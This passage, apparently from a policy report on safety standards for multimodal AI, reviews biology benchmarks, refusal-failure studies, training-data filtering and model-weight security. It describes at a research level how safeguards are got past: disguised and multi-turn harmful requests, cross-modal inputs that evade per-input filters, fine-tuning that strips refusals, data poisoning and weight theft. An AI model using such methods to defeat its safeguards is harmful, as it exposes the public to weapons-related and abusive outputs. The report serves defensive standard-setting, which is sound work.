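All of this access creates security risks. Hurel and colleagues rate the ability to change a model's internals as the most dangerous, because someone could use it to remove safeguards or plant hidden behaviour. Even with black-box access, a rival could collect enough answers to train a partial copy of the model. Stolen passwords and accounts that stay open after a project ends are a problem at every level of access. These ratings are expert judgements, and Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are still hypothetical.

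Most of the proposed controls are familiar from other sensitive work. Evaluators use the model in a secure environment and can't export it. They log in with hardware security keys, and their accounts expire automatically. The developer vets the evaluators and logs their sessions. A contract requires them to destroy data afterwards and report any breach, and it can also protect good-faith researchers from legal action. The Frontier Model Forum adds that the test questions may be hazardous. A set of annotated photographs of dangerous laboratory work needs protection too, and if it leaked into training data, later scores would mean very little.

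### Biology tests that use images

The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, is the best-known test of a dangerous ability that depends on images. SecureBio developed it with the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. It has 322 questions about practical virology, such as growing viruses in tissue culture and working out why an experiment failed. Many require tacit knowledge, which people pick up in the lab and seldom write down. The test covers methods that could serve both medicine and weapons, but leaves out openly hazardous material.

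In the usual format, the model sees several statements and has to identify every correct one, which makes guessing hard. With five statements, a model that marked each one true or false at random would get the whole question right about 3% of the time. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes experts taking biology tests of this type, with 15 to 30 minutes per question and access to any resource except colleagues and language models.

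On the virology test, experts averaged 22.1%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.3% and Claude Mythos Preview 57.4%, according to *RSP Evaluations*, an online summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview. In SecureBio's tests, an unfinished version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test, and GPT-5.6 Sol later reached about 54%. Anthropic and SecureBio may have set up their tests differently, which could explain a gap of two or three points between their results but not the far larger gap between the models and the experts.

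A model's high score on expert questions about laboratory problems still doesn't show that a novice could complete the work with its help. *RSP Evaluations* also summarises a separate trial in which people used models to write virology protocols. Those produced with Mythos Preview had an average of 4.3 critical failures, against 6.6 with Opus 4.6, and none was complete. This is why the Frontier Model Forum wants evaluations to rest on studies of how much people gain from a model, and not only on questions and answers. The virology test is better as a warning sign, and now that several models have passed the expert baseline, developers can't use it to show that a model lacks the ability.

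Some developers run only the questions without images. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from November, excludes 172 of 279 questions because they require images, and warns against treating the result as a score on the full test. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) also uses a text-only set, of 101 questions. Using only text questions is reasonable for a model that can't accept images, but for one that can, it leaves out more than half of the test, including the questions most similar to a novice using a phone camera to get help at the lab bench.

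The totals of 279 and 322 show that more than one version of the test is in use. A standard would have to name the test and its version, and require a separate score for the image questions. Reporting on these tests has often been poor. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared model reports from spring 2025 with a published set of reporting criteria. The report on Gemini 2.5 Pro fully or partially met at most 5 of 19 criteria for any single evaluation, and the report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23.

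### Refusals in video, conversation and sound

In *VMDT*, Potter, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models that generate video from text and 19 that answer questions about video. They gave the generators 780 harmful prompts in 13 risk categories. Some prompts asked for harmful content directly and others disguised the request. They recorded how often each generator failed to refuse and how often it produced a harmful video.

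| Video generator | Requests not refused | Harmful videos, direct requests | Harmful videos, disguised requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoCrafter2 | 100% | 34% | 14% |
| CogVideoX-5B | 100% | 45% | 26% |
| OpenSora 1.2 | 100% | 46% | 21% |
| Vchitect-2.0 | 100% | 46% | 19% |
| Pika | 97% | 52% | 28% |
| Luma | 75% | 19% | 14% |
| Nova Reel | 37% | 8% | 11% |

The first four models in the table are open-source and never refused. VideoCrafter2 still produced a harmful video only about a quarter of the time overall, because it often failed to make what the user asked for. Potter and colleagues also attribute the lower rates for disguised requests to the models' weak ability. If a developer reported only the rate of harmful videos, an incapable model could look safe, and the rate would rise as the model improved.

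Nova Reel is the exception. It refused most direct requests, and disguising them raised its rate of harmful videos slightly. Disguise seems to make a request harder for a generator to follow, so it helps an attacker only when there is a safeguard to get past.

Potter and colleagues also tested models that accept video on 990 pairs of videos and prompts. The open-source models gave harmful answers much more often than the closed ones, and a model's size had no clear relation to its safety.

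Video is hard to judge automatically. In one study, GPT-4o was given ten frames from each generated clip, and its verdicts matched human ones 86% of the time. But the risks tested included rapid flashing that can trigger epileptic seizures, which ten frames from a clip several seconds long could easily miss.

Models also refuse harmful requests less reliably in long conversations. *SafeMT* (Zhu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) paired 2,000 harmful requests with images, turned each into conversations of two, four, six and eight turns, and tested 17 models on the resulting 10,000 samples. Depending on the model, 11% to 41% of answers were unsafe when the request came as a single prompt, compared with 42% to 57% at eight turns. GPT-4o's rate rose from 15% to 51%, and most of that rise had happened by the fourth turn.

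These rates combine failures of very different severity. In areas such as finance and health, Zhu and colleagues counted an answer as unsafe if it lacked a warning that it wasn't professional advice. Leaving out that warning is much less serious than giving instructions for a crime, yet every model failed on financial advice more than 65% of the time. Other AI models also wrote the conversations, and the researchers edited out refusals, so a real user might not have got as far. Only 84.6% of the conversations they checked by hand were both reasonable and still risky.

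Zhu and colleagues combine the results into a safety index, which is one minus a weighted average of the failure rates, multiplied by a factor that penalises inconsistent behaviour. They regard a model that fails early as less safe, so the weights shrink exponentially as the conversation gets longer, and failures after eight turns barely affect the index. A standard should require reporting the failure rate at each conversation length, since most of an hour-long conversation with an assistant may come after the eighth turn.

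The newest of these benchmarks, *Multi2AV-Safety* (Jiang, Miao and colleagues, 2026), covers generators that take in several kinds of media and produce video with sound. It contains 11,024 harmful requests, covering every combination of two or more inputs from text, images, audio and video. In 2,350 requests every input was harmful on its own, in 7,224 only some were, and in 1,450 none was, so the harm appeared only when the model combined the inputs. A filter that checks each input separately would find nothing harmful in that last group. The study also tested eight separate safety filters, and all of them missed a substantial share of the requests.

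Three open-source generators produced the intended harmful content for most of the requests they were tested on: 92% for LTX-2, 79% for daVinci-MagiHuman and 73% for MiniMax-H3. Seedance2, a commercial service with its own safeguards, did so for 34%. Not every generator accepted every combination of inputs, so the ranking of the open-source models is uncertain.

The combinations that most often caused failures differed between models. Seedance2 was weakest when a request combined text, audio and video, with a failure rate of 66%. LTX-2 had its lowest failure rate, 84%, on that same combination. For Seedance2, every combination that included text produced more harm than every combination without it. Failure rates alone can't show whether this is because the safeguards work less well when text is present or because the generator follows instructions better.

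The pattern from Nova Reel appeared again. Requests altered to evade detection succeeded more often than direct ones against Seedance2 (45% versus 31%), but less often against all three open-source models.

Three AI judges agreed on only 62% of the generated videos, and they sometimes missed harm that depended on picture and sound together. Jiang and colleagues therefore used three human experts, who all agreed on 96%. Assessing the 32,592 outputs took nearly 98,000 judgements. Few companies will do that before every release, so a standard needs to specify how accurate an automatic judge must be in each modality before a developer can rely on it.

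Safety training on text probably carries over in part to other modalities, but a developer can't assume that it has. In *SafeMT*, 12 of the 17 models gave unsafe answers to fewer than a fifth of single requests with an image, so adding an image didn't make most of their answers unsafe. Some of those models may have had separate safety training on images, which makes it hard to say how much carried over from text. Most of them are also well behind today's models. OpenAI reports that Astra is much more robust than its predecessor, including in longer conversations, and that it generally did better on requests combining text and images, though those image tests don't cover speech or video.

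The company could measure the transfer directly by giving the same model 300 harmful requests twice, once typed and once spoken. Suppose the model refuses 12 only when they are typed and two only when they are spoken. If speech made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1.3% of the time. That would be good evidence that speech had weakened the model's refusals, even though the overall failure rates differed by only about three percentage points.

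### How many trials are enough

A developer that runs 300 independent trials and sees no failures can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 1%. If the model fails with probability *p* on each trial, the chance of 300 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.00994, or 0.99%.

With no failures, the upper bound is roughly three divided by the number of trials. A single failure in the 300 trials raises it to about 1.6%, and the developer would need roughly 475 trials in total, with no further failure, to bring it back to 1%.

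The number of trials grows quickly as modalities are added. A request to a model that accepts text, images, audio and video can use one or more of these, which gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 combinations. At 300 trials per combination, testing for a single harm takes 4,500 trials. If the model can reply in either text or speech and the company wants to test both, it takes 9,000.

Even with 4,500 trials, the 95% confidence applies to each combination separately, not to all 15 together. If the true failure rate were 1% in all 15, there would be about a 53% chance that at least one combination passed all 300 of its trials. To be 95% confident about all 15 at once, the developer would need about 570 clean trials of each, or roughly 8,500 in total.

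The trials also have to be independent. Thirty requests reworded ten times each make 300 prompts, but if the model responds the same way to every version of a request, the developer has effectively run 30 trials, and the bound is closer to 10% than to 1%. Missed harmful answers also raise the bound. If the judge detects only 80% of them, 300 trials with no detected harm show that the true rate is below about 1.25%.

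None of these calculations covers a determined adversary. The 1% bound describes requests drawn from the same pool as the test, while an attacker looks for requests that the testers didn't think of. An attacker who finds a method that always works can keep using it, however rare it was in the test. Even without such a method, an attacker with a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

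OpenAI's tests of longer conversations with Astra come closer to measuring this. Automated attackers respond to the model's answers and change their approach. The model passes at a given number of attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. A standard could require results in that form, along with the attackers' skill, time and level of access. These results would show how much effort the safeguards had withstood, but they wouldn't prove that the model was secure, because the next attacker might be better.

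### Choosing which combinations to test

Testing needs to cover more than the inputs people use most, even though this takes much more work, because attackers don't have to behave like typical users. Testing only the largest combination can miss higher failure rates in smaller ones. Seedance2 failed 36% of the time when a request used all four inputs, but 66% of the time with text, audio and video. Testing only pairs would also have missed this, since none of the three pairs within that three-input combination had a failure rate above 53%. The mix of attack types differed between combinations, which may explain part of the gap, but assuming it explains the whole gap would be risky.

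The Frontier Model Forum faces a similar problem with languages, since there are more than 7,000. It suggests full testing for the most important ones, basic testing for others and a minimum level of safety for the rest, with broader coverage for attacks. A standard could treat modalities similarly. For each harm, the developer would run 60 trials of each of the 15 combinations, or 900 in total. If a combination had no failures, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 5%, so this many trials is enough to expose a badly neglected input.

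The developer would then run another 240 trials on each of six combinations, bringing each to 300. Two could be the combinations that best fit the expected path to harm, such as video with speech for someone seeking help at a laboratory bench, and two could be those with the worst results in the first round. An outside evaluator would choose the last two and keep them secret until the developer had finished its safety training. The total would be 900 + 1,440 = 2,340 trials per harm, about half as many as testing every combination fully would take. Skilled testers would try to find out whether any failure was an isolated mistake or something an attacker could repeat.

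## Controlling and auditing the training data

A model gets many of its dangerous abilities from its training data, so a developer can try to prevent some of them by choosing that data carefully. To train a model that can process video, developers need a large collection of clips and captioned pictures. Teams that searched training text for dangerous passages must then also examine material that contains little or no text.

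The UK government divided this work into four practices: collect data responsibly, audit it before training, act on what the audit finds, and let outsiders examine it. It recommended removing data as only one layer of protection, alongside safety training and filters on live use, because a model may infer information that its developer removed.

### Collecting, auditing and acting

To collect data responsibly, a developer first checks that it has a legal basis for using personal data and considers whether copyright applies. The government also suggested collecting no more data than necessary, since a smaller dataset has less room for harmful material, and exploring "data pruning", in which developers discard the less useful examples.

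Auditors look for misinformation and for dangerous, private, biased and abusive material. They also record where the data came from and how much there is of each kind. The government called the amount and variety of data simple, reliable predictors of risk, and these measures help where targeted searches work badly. Some searches need specialists, because a general reviewer may not recognise a video of a hazardous virology technique.

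An audit can also explain a test result. If the assistant turns out to be good at diagnosing failed virus cultures, the company can search its training videos for laboratory demonstrations and estimate how much they contributed.

Besides deleting material, a developer can respond to an audit by adding data to correct an imbalance or using labelled harmful examples to teach the model to refuse. It can also use the findings in a risk assessment before training begins, when there is no model to test yet.

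### Tools for each kind of data

| Data | Common tools | What gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Keyword lists and classifiers | Unusual or coded wording |
| Images | Matching against known illegal images; classifiers | New images, and writing inside pictures |
| Audio | Transcription followed by text filters; sound classifiers | Misheard technical terms, and sounds other than speech |
| Video | Image tools on sampled frames; audio tools on the soundtrack | Brief scenes, and actions that make sense only across several frames |

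A keyword list takes little compute but is imprecise, because a vaccine paper and a weapons manual share much of their vocabulary. A classifier is a model that scores each item, and the developer removes everything above a chosen cutoff. Lowering the cutoff removes more harmful material but also more harmless material. Developers use both methods, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025).

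Software finds known illegal images by reducing each picture to a short fingerprint, called a hash, and looking for it in a database of hashes from confirmed abuse images. A perceptual hash stays nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses the picture, so it catches more copies than a cryptographic hash, which changes completely if a single pixel changes. The developer can search this way without holding any illegal images, but the search can't find an image that nobody has reported yet.

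For speech, the simplest method is to transcribe a recording and run the text filters on the transcript. The technical terms on the keyword list are often the hardest words to transcribe. Suppose a filter needs two listed terms to flag a document, and the transcriber gets each term right 70% of the time. If a recording contains exactly two such terms and the errors are independent, the filter will flag it only 49% of the time. Video adds a sampling problem because software that checks one frame every ten seconds has a one-in-five chance of capturing a slide shown for two seconds.

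Developers also check whether captions match their pictures by comparing the vectors an encoder produces for each, and they discard pairs whose vectors are too dissimilar. This is mainly a quality check, but it has some value for safety because a keyword search of captions works only if the captions describe the pictures. A mismatch can also indicate data poisoning, in which an attacker plants mislabelled examples to damage a model or teach it a hidden response. However, a caption such as "a family at the beach" can match a picture well and still omit a detail that matters for safety.

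*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 20 automated ways of finding children in captioned images. Captions and images both helped detection, but the best method found only 94% of the children and needed a lot of computing power.

### The abuse images in LAION-5B

The best-known failure of a training-data audit involved LAION-5B, a public dataset of more than five billion links to captioned web images, released by the German nonprofit LAION in 2022. Developers used it to train image generators, including early versions of Stable Diffusion. According to Creţu and colleagues, LAION had already tried to clean the dataset by using hashes and keywords to remove abuse images, and by scoring the remaining images for how likely they were to be unsafe for work.

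In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that he had used hash matching, followed by a search for pictures similar to the matches, to find 3,226 entries in LAION-5B that he suspected were child sexual abuse material. Outside organisations confirmed about a thousand of them. LAION withdrew the dataset and in August 2024 released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations and other partners. The new release didn't change models already trained on the old dataset or remove copies that people had downloaded.

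Thiel's count amounts to less than one entry in a million, but at that rate a dataset of this size can still hold thousands of illegal images.

### Filtering 5 billion images

Suppose the company collects 5 billion images and one in a million is prohibited. It uses a filter that catches 95% of prohibited images and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones.

| | Prohibited images | Harmless images |
|---|---|---|
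| In the dataset | 5,000 | 4,999,995,000 |
| Flagged by the filter | 4,750 | About 5 million |
| Left in the dataset | 250 | About 4.995 billion |

Only about one flagged image in 1,050 is prohibited. If reviewers spent ten seconds on each flagged image, they would need nearly 14,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work for one person. Deleting everything the filter flags takes far less work and removes only 0.1% of the dataset. But the wrongly flagged images will be concentrated in certain subjects. A filter for child abuse material will probably remove many ordinary family photographs and medical images, and the model may become worse at those subjects.

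The company could run a second filter that also catches 95% of prohibited images. If the two filters made unrelated mistakes, only 12 or 13 prohibited images would remain. In practice, different classifiers often miss the same images, so the real number would be higher. Combining hash matching with a classifier should work better than combining two similar classifiers, because hash matching and classifiers fail for different reasons.

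How much the remaining 250 images matter depends on why they are prohibited. Every abuse image left in the data is a record of a crime against a child, whether or not the model learns anything from it. With pictures of dangerous laboratory work, the company mainly needs to know whether the model learned the technique, and 250 redundant pictures may teach it very little. A standard therefore needs to limit how much illegal content remains in the data and require companies to test the trained model for dangerous knowledge.

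For both, a standard should require the developer to report the filter's miss rate and false-alarm rate separately for each modality and each kind of content. The developer would measure these rates on labelled examples not used to build the filter. For illegal images, an organisation legally allowed to hold them would have to run the test. If the filter caught 950 of 1,000 test images, the true detection rate could plausibly be between about 93.5% and 96.2%, which would leave between 190 and 325 prohibited images in the company's dataset. The standard should also require a second detection method of a different type and, because databases of known images keep growing, a new search before each training run.

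### China's numerical rules

China already sets numerical requirements for auditing training data in two national standards that took effect on 1 November 2025. The State Administration for Market Regulation issued the general standard, GB/T 45654, as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), and a more detailed companion, GB/T 45652, as *Cybersecurity technology—Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025). Both cover text, images, audio and video, and require developers to filter all training data before using it.

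The general standard sets these checks:

| Check | Sample | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Each data source, before and after collection | Random sample, with no fixed size | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Manual check of each modality | At least 4,000 items | At least 96% pass |
| Software check of each modality | At least 10% of the data | At least 98% pass |

The companion standard uses the same pass rates but draws the 4,000 items from all the training data combined. If audio made up 1% of a company's data, a random sample would contain only about 40 recordings. The general standard samples each modality separately, which is a better approach for a multimodal standard.

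The companion is more specific about tools. It requires developers to have keyword lists and classifiers for text, recognition models or similar mechanisms for images, and tools that process and filter audio. For video, they must combine the image and audio methods and add one designed for video. Each type of data must come from at least two sources, each supplying at least 1% of that type. The companion recommends checking for poisoned data but does not require it.

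A sample of 4,000 is large enough to measure a common problem. If 96% of the items pass, the margin of error is only about 0.6 percentage points. But it is far too small to find rare material. A sample of 4,000 from the company's unfiltered images would have a 0.4% chance of containing any of the 5,000 prohibited pictures. The software check would cover 500 million images, including about 500 prohibited ones, but the dataset would still pass, because a 98% pass rate allows 10 million failures. If the company ran the check with the classifier it used for filtering, the check would miss the same images.

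The rules also serve purposes that other countries may not share. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated a draft of the companion standard as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024). According to CSET, the draft's idea of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. Standards writers elsewhere could borrow the sampling method without the list of prohibited content. Chinese developers may not meet the stricter requirements. In a note on the general standard, CSET called their enforceability unclear, given the intense competition in China's AI industry.

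### How well filtering limits dangerous abilities

The strongest evidence for filtering comes from experiments with text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained some models on all the data and removed documents related to biological threats before training the others.

Their full filter had two stages. First, a language model listed key terms from 24,453 documents on biology that could be misused. About 92% of the training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and stayed in. A small classifier, trained on examples labelled by experts and by a language model, then screened the rest. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

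The researchers compared two versions of the filter. The stronger one skipped the classifier and removed every document that contained two or more terms. This cut 8.4% of the main training data and 9.4% of the data for a final training phase. The weaker one filtered the main data the same way but used the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 5.0% of the data.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons. They found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone, and also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge showed no clear decline.

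Filtering's most impressive result was its resistance to tampering. Earlier safeguards usually failed within several hundred steps of further training. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on the kind of biology text they had removed, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, and the models still resisted relearning it. This shows that filtering makes the removed knowledge harder to restore, but the attack took about 17 hours on two powerful chips, and a well-funded attacker could afford much more computation.

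The filtered models could still use dangerous information when the researchers included a passage containing the answer with each question. Someone with the right scientific paper, or a model with a search tool, could therefore get around the filter. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, reduced this problem, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied passages. O'Brien and colleagues point out that this weakness is less serious for threats where the information is easy to find, because a person could search for it without the model.

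The experiment also tested only factual knowledge, using small, text-only models that answered single questions. A frontier model trained on far more data has more chances to infer what is missing.

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, provides a test on a much larger model. Before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported the results on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

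| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, and the released model was still very capable at hacking. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains. Removing material from this later training would not erase what K3 had already learned.

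Filtering probably worked better in the biology experiment because it targeted facts that a model can't easily derive. Hacking, by contrast, depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot was trying to improve. The Frontier Model Forum says that removing everything that could help an attacker would also make a model much less useful to people who defend computer systems.

Moonshot's comparison is still a good example for a standard to follow, because it shows what filtering did to one product. A developer that claims a safety benefit from filtering should test versions trained with and without the removed data, if it has the resources. For the largest models, it might have to compare smaller ones instead, which would be weaker evidence.

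### Why a model may still learn what the developer removed

A model can combine harmless concepts into a prohibited result. An image generator that has learned to depict children and also adult sexual content may be able to produce child-abuse images, even if its training data contained none. Child-safety organisations including Thorn therefore recommend keeping pictures of children out of any dataset that contains adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations.

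Creţu and colleagues tested this approach using an image of a child wearing glasses as a harmless substitute for the prohibited image. They removed as many pictures of children as they could from two public datasets, trained image generators on what remained, and asked people to judge the results. The filtered models were harder to misuse, but someone trying different prompts still needed at most 12 to have a high probability of getting the image. If "high" meant 95%, each prompt would have worked about 22% of the time. The children in the images looked at least six years older than those from the unfiltered models, which suggests filtering changed what the models learned without removing the concept.

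Part of the problem is that detectors miss some images of children. If one in a hundred of the company's 5 billion images showed a child, a detector that found 94% of them would miss 3 million. Even perfect filtering wouldn't solve the problem for open-weight models, because further training could put a concept back, as Creţu and colleagues found. They concluded that current methods offer limited protection for closed models and none for open ones.

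In the biology experiment, O'Brien and colleagues removed a large body of specialised knowledge, which took a lot of further training to restore. A child wearing glasses, by contrast, is a simple visual concept, and a model that can already draw people needs to learn very little more to produce it. How well filtering resists tampering therefore seems to depend on what the developer removes, so a standard shouldn't treat success in one area as evidence that filtering will work in another.

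A developer can get stronger protection by removing a broader concept from the training data. Creţu and colleagues describe an earlier image generator that could not depict people after its developers removed all pictures of them. Few customers would want that product. Removing only children still made it harder for models to generate playgrounds and changed how they depicted women and mothers.

A model might also learn in one modality what a developer removed from another. The developer could delete every text document on a dangerous laboratory method and still train on a recorded lecture, a scanned page or a video that explains it. Because these inputs feed a shared network, the model might then answer a typed question with knowledge from the video.

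The evidence for this route is indirect. O'Brien and colleagues trained only on text, so their results can't show whether images or speech would have restored the missing knowledge. The closest finding is that their filtered models could use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, but learning from training data is a different process. A direct test would be to train two small multimodal models on the same filtered text, one with filtered images and recordings and the other with unfiltered ones, and then ask both the same typed questions.

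Components that a company didn't train are another possible source. Developers of image generators often train only the network that produces the picture and reuse an existing text encoder, as Creţu and colleagues did. If the company in the example buys its video encoder, the supplier's training data may contain what the company removed from its own. A standard should require developers to list every pre-trained component and either obtain an audit of its training data or treat that data as unfiltered.

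### Fine-tuning data and customers' own data

After the main training, developers fine-tune a model on smaller datasets to teach it a style, a skill or a set of rules. The UK government warned that these datasets have a disproportionately large influence on the model's behaviour and recommended auditing them too, including those that customers supply. For example, a bank might fine-tune a developer's model on recordings of its support calls, which could include thousands of customers' voices and account details.

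China's companion standard is stricter about fine-tuning data than about other training data. After filtering, the fine-tuning data must contain no known safety risks, and an assessor checks at least 10% of it or 1,000 items. If the data came from another AI model, the developer must record the provider, the version and the date.

Auditing each item of training data isn't enough, because harmless data can also weaken a safeguard. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the models trained on filtered data still lacked knowledge of the dangerous biology. Similarly, fine-tuning on a handful of ordinary photographs can enable an image generator to depict a particular person in new scenes, and whether that is acceptable depends on how the customer uses it.

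A standard should therefore require an automated audit of the data before a customer fine-tunes a model, and a repeat of the main safety tests afterwards, in every modality the customised model accepts or produces. The company can run both checks without its staff reading the bank's calls, which would address much of the privacy concern. Neither check is possible once somebody has downloaded the weights and trains the model on their own computers.

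### Letting outsiders examine the data

Developers have reasons to keep training data private. It is commercially valuable, it may contain personal information, and a list of dangerous material found in an audit would help people who want to misuse it. The UK government suggested giving auditors access through systems that protect privacy, or through synthetic datasets with sensitive information removed. It also suggested publishing a general account of the data and the audit, and sharing sensitive details only with regulators and outside auditors.

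A synthetic dataset can help an auditor test a filter, but it can't show what was in the real data. To check the real data, the auditor needs to draw its own random sample and run its own detection tools inside the developer's systems. The auditor could also design harmless marked files to trigger the filter, plant them in the raw data, and later count how many got through. This would show if the developer had filtered the text but forgotten to filter the video.

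Developers' public accounts have been too vague to allow such checks. In August 2025 O'Brien and colleagues found that several frontier developers mentioned filtering their training data for harmful content, but none gave precise details of what they removed, how, how much, or how they judged the result. A standard could require these four details for every modality. A company would then have to disclose, for example, if it had filtered all its text and images but checked only one frame in every ten seconds of video.

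## Protecting the model weights

Most of a developer's safeguards no longer apply once someone steals the model weights. The stolen model will still lack any knowledge the developer filtered out of the training data, but input filters, account bans and monitoring run on the developer's servers, so the thief can use the model without them. The thief can also train it further until it stops refusing harmful requests, and the developer cannot recall the stolen copy or fix flaws in it.

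Stealing a model is also far cheaper than training one. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites estimates that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and that generating a thousand tokens costs less than half a cent. A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. RAND counts one and perhaps two cases in which a leading model has already leaked irretrievably, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

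Model weights are easier to guard than a developer's other secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company can keep weights on a few secured servers, whereas its research know-how is in code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed about 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting old software to bribery and armed break-ins. It then described five levels of security, each designed to stop a more capable attacker than the one before. Every level includes the controls of the levels below it.

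| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the controls it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers with no particular target | Multi-factor login; a log of who opened the weights |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; hardware security keys; an outside penetration test |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Strict limits on access; approval by at least two people; an insider-threat programme |
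| 4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data; four independent layers of defence |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights; eight independent layers |

In 2024 RAND judged that no company could yet reach level 5. According to multipliercg's *Securing AI from exfiltration*, the SL5 Task Force is trying to turn that level into a standard companies can adopt.

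At level 3, RAND would let no more than 20 people copy the weights. Up to 50 could work with them directly on an isolated network, and up to 100 could run their own code on them through a system that limits the output. Everyone else would see only the model's answers. Several people, including a senior executive, would have to approve any full copy. Two people would have to approve any change to security-critical code. Level 4 adds a delay of at least 24 hours, so that an attacker who has taken over two employees' laptops can't propose and approve a change overnight.

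Level 2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. Level 3 adds background checks, repeat screening every six months for people with access, and training in reporting suspicious behaviour. RAND cites a US Defense Department finding that in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. The UK government also suggested making the board responsible for security and matching each worker's screening to the risks of the role.

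At level 4, RAND no longer relies on ordinary software and hardware to be secure. The weights are stored on separate machines, and data passes in and out through simple chips that can't run arbitrary code. RAND also recommends confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted except inside a sealed part of the processor that runs only audited code. Its experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was important, though the technology was not ready for production use in mid-2024.

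Penetration testers try to break in to check whether these defenses work. At level 3, an elite outside team receives the system's design, its code and an employee's login, because a real attacker might have them. At level 4, the company also installs software that sits next to the weights and keeps trying to send data out.

RAND says its lists of controls are not a standard. The experts largely agreed on levels 1 and 2. At the higher levels, some thought the weights could never be safe unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought this was unnecessary or unworkable. They also disagreed about whether limits on outgoing data worked at all. Level 4 bars third parties from the weights, which rules out the white-box access that some outside evaluators need.

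### What the companies promise

| Company | Threshold | Security for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Help with CBRN attacks or cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | Level 2+ |
| Google DeepMind | AI progress substantially faster because of the model | Level 3 |
| Google DeepMind | Full automation of any of its AI research teams | Level 4, if the whole field adopts it |
| Anthropic | Help with known chemical or biological weapons | Its current "ASL-3" protections or better |
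| Anthropic | Help with novel chemical or biological weapons | At least ASL-3; recommends roughly level 4 for the industry |
| Anthropic | Automated research | Ambitious security research projects; recommends roughly level 4 for the industry |
| OpenAI | High | Sufficient safeguards before release |
| OpenAI | Critical | Sufficient safeguards during development as well |

Google DeepMind added "2+" to RAND's scale to mean level 2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. The company aligns itself with the goals of RAND's levels but does not promise the specific controls.

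Google DeepMind justifies level 2+ for biological weapons by arguing that the people who would gain most from the model's help are unlikely to be skilled at stealing the weights. This is reasonable if the thief and the user are the same person, but a skilled group could steal the weights and post them online for anyone to use. Google DeepMind accepts that a leak could be highly damaging.

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers its ASL-3 security standard is meant to stop, excluding sophisticated insiders. It argued that the biological threat came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that a jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft. The argument depends on a stolen copy not being widely shared.

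OpenAI's promises are about outcomes, so they don't specify which controls are sufficient. With Astra, for example, the company chose to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Its newer governance framework is more specific. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* lists encryption of the weights, multi-factor login, approval by several people, and alignment with ISO 27001 and SOC 2, two general information security schemes. Certification under these schemes can show that a company manages security properly, but not which attackers it could stop from stealing the weights.

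Companies do not publish where they stand on RAND's scale. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on data centres and model weights, estimated that most frontier developers were finishing level 2 and moving to level 3. If that guess is right, they were well short of the level 4 that Anthropic recommends.

California's law on safety frameworks took effect in January 2026. Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply with the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. The new document covers how Anthropic protects its model weights.

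### Clauses that depend on rivals

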